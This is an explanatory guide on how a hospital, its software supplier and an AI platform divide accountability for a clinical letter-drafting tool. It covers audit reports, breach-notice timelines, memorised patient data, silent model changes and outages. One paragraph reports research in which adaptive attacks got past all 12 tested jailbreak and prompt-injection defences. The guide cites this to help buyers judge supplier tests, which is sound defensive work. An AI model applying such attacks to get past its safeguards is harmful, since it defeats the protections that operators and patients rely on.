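Attestations are the easiest type to misread. A SOC 2 Type II report gives an outside auditor's opinion on whether a company's controls worked over a period, often a year. An accurate report can still leave out the fine-tuning service the hospital uses, for example because the service is new. OpenAI warns that its beta services haven't had the same security measures or auditing as its other services. The hospital should therefore check that the report's scope description includes its service before reading the auditor's conclusion.

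Tests can be misleading too. Zhou and colleagues describe work by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. They got past all 12, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. A supplier's test report should therefore state whether the testers knew how the defence worked and how many attempts they made.

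An auditor who samples from a supplier's own list will miss whatever the supplier left off it. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to get a complete inventory of models and compare it with training logs, model stores and deployment records before choosing a sample. If the software firm lists three fine-tuned models and the platform's logs show five fine-tuning jobs, somebody has to explain the other two jobs. They may have failed, or they may have produced forgotten copies that contain patients' details.

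CoSAI also lists the minimum a customer should get from each type of supplier. A platform should provide a SOC 2 Type II report, a summary of a penetration test (a simulated break-in) and its commitments on responding to incidents. A model developer should provide documentation of the model and its training data, the results of bias tests and simulated attacks, and a list of software components. Nothing on the platform's list identifies which model the platform is serving, so the hospital has to ask for that separately.

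The amount of evidence should increase with the system's independence. According to CoSAI, a system that acts only after a person approves, such as one that drafts documents, should have evidence that the approval step works and a quarterly test of people's ability to stop the system. But a log entry shows only that a doctor clicked "approve". If doctors typically approve a two-page letter after four seconds, the log is evidence that the safeguard has failed.

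The hospital may also not be entitled to see the platform's audit reports, because in this case the software firm is the platform's customer and receives them. OpenAI treats such reports as its confidential information. Anthropic lets a customer appoint an outside auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. If the platform's terms had a similar clause, the software firm could appoint the hospital's auditor.

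### What customers can't verify alone

Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider, and a customer can't adopt any of them without the provider's cooperation. Eight let a model answer prompts that the provider can't read, but researchers have demonstrated only two of those eight on models with at least seven billion weights. The other two protections are confidential computing and zkLLM's proofs of which model gave an answer.

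The review covers 20 defences against the provider, six of which customers can use on their own. Five disguise or hold back parts of a prompt, and the sixth is model equality testing. None of the six helps the hospital much. Disguising words protects names better than meaning, and a letter about a very rare disease may identify a patient even without a name. The hospital also has no trusted copy of a commercial model to test against, so it can only compare the service's answers with earlier ones.

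The hospital therefore has to get the provider's cooperation written into the contract before signing it. It could require the platform to use confidential computing and let the hospital check the signed statement of which software is running. It could also ask for TOPLOC, a method where the provider supplies compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. An outside checker can use these to detect a change in the model, the prompt or the numerical precision.

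A provider that agrees to all this may still leave gaps between its protections. Zhou and colleagues found no study that tested how protections in different parts of a service work together. For example, confidential hardware might keep the platform's administrators from reading prompts while a shared cache still leaks those prompts to other customers. A supplier should state which parts of the service its claim covers and what it assumes about the rest.

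### A patient's details appear in a draft

At 09:00 on a Monday, an engineer investigating a fault at the platform sees a draft letter that includes another patient's name and diagnosis. The platform has 48 hours to tell its customer, the software firm. The firm has 48 hours to tell the hospital, and the hospital has 72 hours to tell the regulator.

48 + 48 + 72 = 168 hours

If each party uses all its time, the regulator hears at 09:00 the following Monday, seven days after the discovery. Every party may still have met its contractual deadline, because each one's clock starts only when it learns of the breach. (The law also requires processors to avoid undue delay, so 48 hours is a limit and not an entitlement.)

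| Contract terms | Calculation | Time until the regulator hears |
|---|---|---|
| Each supplier has 48 hours | 48 + 48 + 72 | 7 days |
| Each supplier has 24 hours | 24 + 24 + 72 | 5 days |
| Platform tells the hospital directly within 48 hours | 48 + 72 | 5 days |
| Platform tells the hospital directly within 24 hours | 24 + 72 | 4 days |
| A supplier promises only "without undue delay" | No fixed sum | Unknown |

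The most useful term requires the platform to notify the hospital at the same time as the firm. This term alone saves two days, and it saves more if the firm later adds another subcontractor. A platform that deals only with account holders may refuse. The hospital could then hold the account itself, or the firm could register a hospital mailbox as the account's security contact, if the platform allows that.

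The wording of the notice clause can matter more than the number of hours. Anthropic defines a security breach as a breach of its own security that exposes, alters or destroys the customer's personal data. If a model repeats a letter from its training data, nobody has necessarily breached the supplier's security, so a supplier with the same definition could argue that its 48-hour notice period never started. The hospital's contracts should require notice whenever a supplier sees patients' details in an answer where they don't belong, whatever the cause.

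The matrix then has to show who must fix the problem, which depends on where the details came from:

1. The software firm looks up the prompt in the tool's logs. If the other patient's details are there, the tool fetched the wrong record, and the firm is accountable.
2. If they aren't, the hospital searches the letters used for fine-tuning. If it finds the passage, the model has probably memorised it, and the hospital is accountable.
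3. If the details are in neither place, the platform has to find out whether they leaked from someone else's request.

In this case, the hospital finds the passage in 30 nearly identical letters. Its records system had saved a new copy each time someone corrected a typing error, and nobody removed the duplicates before fine-tuning. The hospital is accountable, so it pays for cleaning the data and retraining the model. Meanwhile, the firm switches the tool to the original model, which was never trained on the letters.

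The hospital could have caught this earlier by adding a few letters about invented patients to the data before fine-tuning, some once and some 30 times. It could then have given the finished model the opening of each letter and checked whether the model continued with the invented details. If it did, that would be a good reason not to put the model into use, though a pass wouldn't prove that every real letter is safe.

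### The platform silently changes the model

In March, the platform starts storing the fine-tuned weights at lower precision to save memory, and tells nobody. The drafts still read well, but they leave out medication doses more often. Each doctor sees only a few drafts and corrects them without reporting anything.

The platform is accountable for the integrity of the model's answers, but it has little reason to report a change it has made. The software firm is better placed to detect the change. Every week, the firm can send the model the same 100 invented cases and compare the drafts with those it recorded when the hospital approved the model. It should count missing doses as well as differences in wording, because the doses matter more to patients.

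Suppose the firm sets its test to raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. A weekly test would produce two or three false alarms a year (52 × 0.05 = 2.6), and the platform might start to ignore them. If the firm repeats the test after each alarm and acts only on a second one, the expected number falls to 0.13 a year (52 × 0.05²), or about one in eight years, assuming the two results are independent. The second test will also miss some real changes that the first one caught, particularly small ones.

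A confirmed alarm shows that something has changed, but not what. The firm may have edited its own prompt and forgotten, so it should check the tool's records first and then ask for the platform's. ETSI lets developers choose whether to show operators the developers' log of changes to prompts and settings, so the contract should require the platform to hand over its change records within a fixed time, such as two working days.

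The hospital's contract should identify the approved version, including its precision, and require notice and a new test before any change. If the platform breaks that term, it should have to restore the approved version and refund the fees for the affected period. Without such terms, the hospital may have no remedy even if the platform admits the change. A platform that sells its service "as is", as Anthropic does, hasn't promised any particular precision. OpenAI's warranty helps more, but only if the documentation describes the feature that changed.

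The refund is of limited use because the hospital can't check the bill either. Under its agreement, OpenAI calculates the usage it charges for, and a customer has 30 days from the invoice date to dispute the bill. The software firm can at least keep its own count of the tokens it sends and receives, but that count won't include hidden reasoning tokens.

### The platform fails

A six-hour outage of the platform uses up more than eight months of the downtime that a 99.9 per cent availability target allows.

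Under the matrix, the platform is accountable for restoring the model and the software firm for keeping the tool working. The firm can't move the fine-tuned model elsewhere, because the platform won't release the commercial model's weights. The firm therefore switches the tool to a different model on another platform, which the hospital has already approved and tested. The new model's drafts are worse but usable.

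Then the fallback fails too, because the firm had never tested it with a full day's traffic. Both suppliers are accountable for software, but no cell in the matrix covers getting letters to family doctors while the software is down. Patients are waiting to go home, and the newest doctors have never written a discharge letter without the tool.

Only the hospital can fill that gap. It should add a row for discharge letters during an outage, name itself as accountable, keep a template that doctors can complete by hand, and have them practise using it. Nobody would have found this gap by reading the matrix, since every cell had a name in it.

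If the platform owes a credit for missing its target, the credit goes to the software firm, which holds the account. The hospital gets nothing unless the firm has promised to pass the credit on or has given its own uptime commitment. Neither payment is likely to cover a morning of doctors' overtime, so the hospital should treat it as an incentive for the suppliers rather than as insurance.

### Signs that a division has failed

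CoSAI describes several ways divisions of responsibility go wrong in practice. For example, separate contracts leave blind spots between suppliers, and staff use AI tools that nobody approved or monitored. CoSAI gives no figures for how common these problems are, but an organisation can look for signs of them in its own matrix.

An empty cell is the easiest sign to spot, but some assets may not have a row at all. For example, the software firm may have copied 500 letters to a test server, or a doctor may be pasting notes into a personal chatbot account. The hospital can look for missing rows by following one real letter from the ward to the family doctor and listing every system that stores a copy.

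When a cell names two owners, usually the parties couldn't agree or the asset is really two assets. If the software firm and the platform are both listed as owners of the logs, each may expect the other to keep the records for long enough. Splitting the row solves the problem if each party controls its own logs. If the parties still can't agree on one owner, they should resolve that dispute before an incident.

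The owner of a duty needs the access to carry it out. For example, CoSAI's own table on employees' use of outside AI tools makes the tool's provider accountable for data governance. The provider can control what happens to a document after it arrives, but it can't know which documents a hospital has forbidden staff to upload. A simple test is to ask each owner to demonstrate the duty. If the person accountable for deleting the fine-tuned weights has to ask another company for a password, either someone else should be listed in that cell or the current owner needs access.

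Evidence nobody reads is the hardest sign to notice because the files look complete. The hospital may have a SOC 2 report for every year but no record of anyone asking a question about one. It can ask the person who filed the latest report which services it covers and which problems the auditor found. Someone who has read the report can answer in a minute. The Cloud Security Alliance also wants auditors to check whether the company fixed the problems found in earlier audits, which is a good way to find reports that people filed without reading.

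A rehearsal can reveal all four problems at once. Under CoSAI's 90-day rollout plan, responsibility matrices go into supplier contracts in the first month, and discussion exercises and tests of coordination with suppliers take place in the third. A useful exercise for the hospital would start with a message to the platform's security contact on a Saturday evening, reporting that a draft contains an invented patient's details. The hospital then measures how long the news takes to reach its own duty manager. If the contracts allow 48 hours at each step and nobody has called by Wednesday night, the deadlines are not working in practice.
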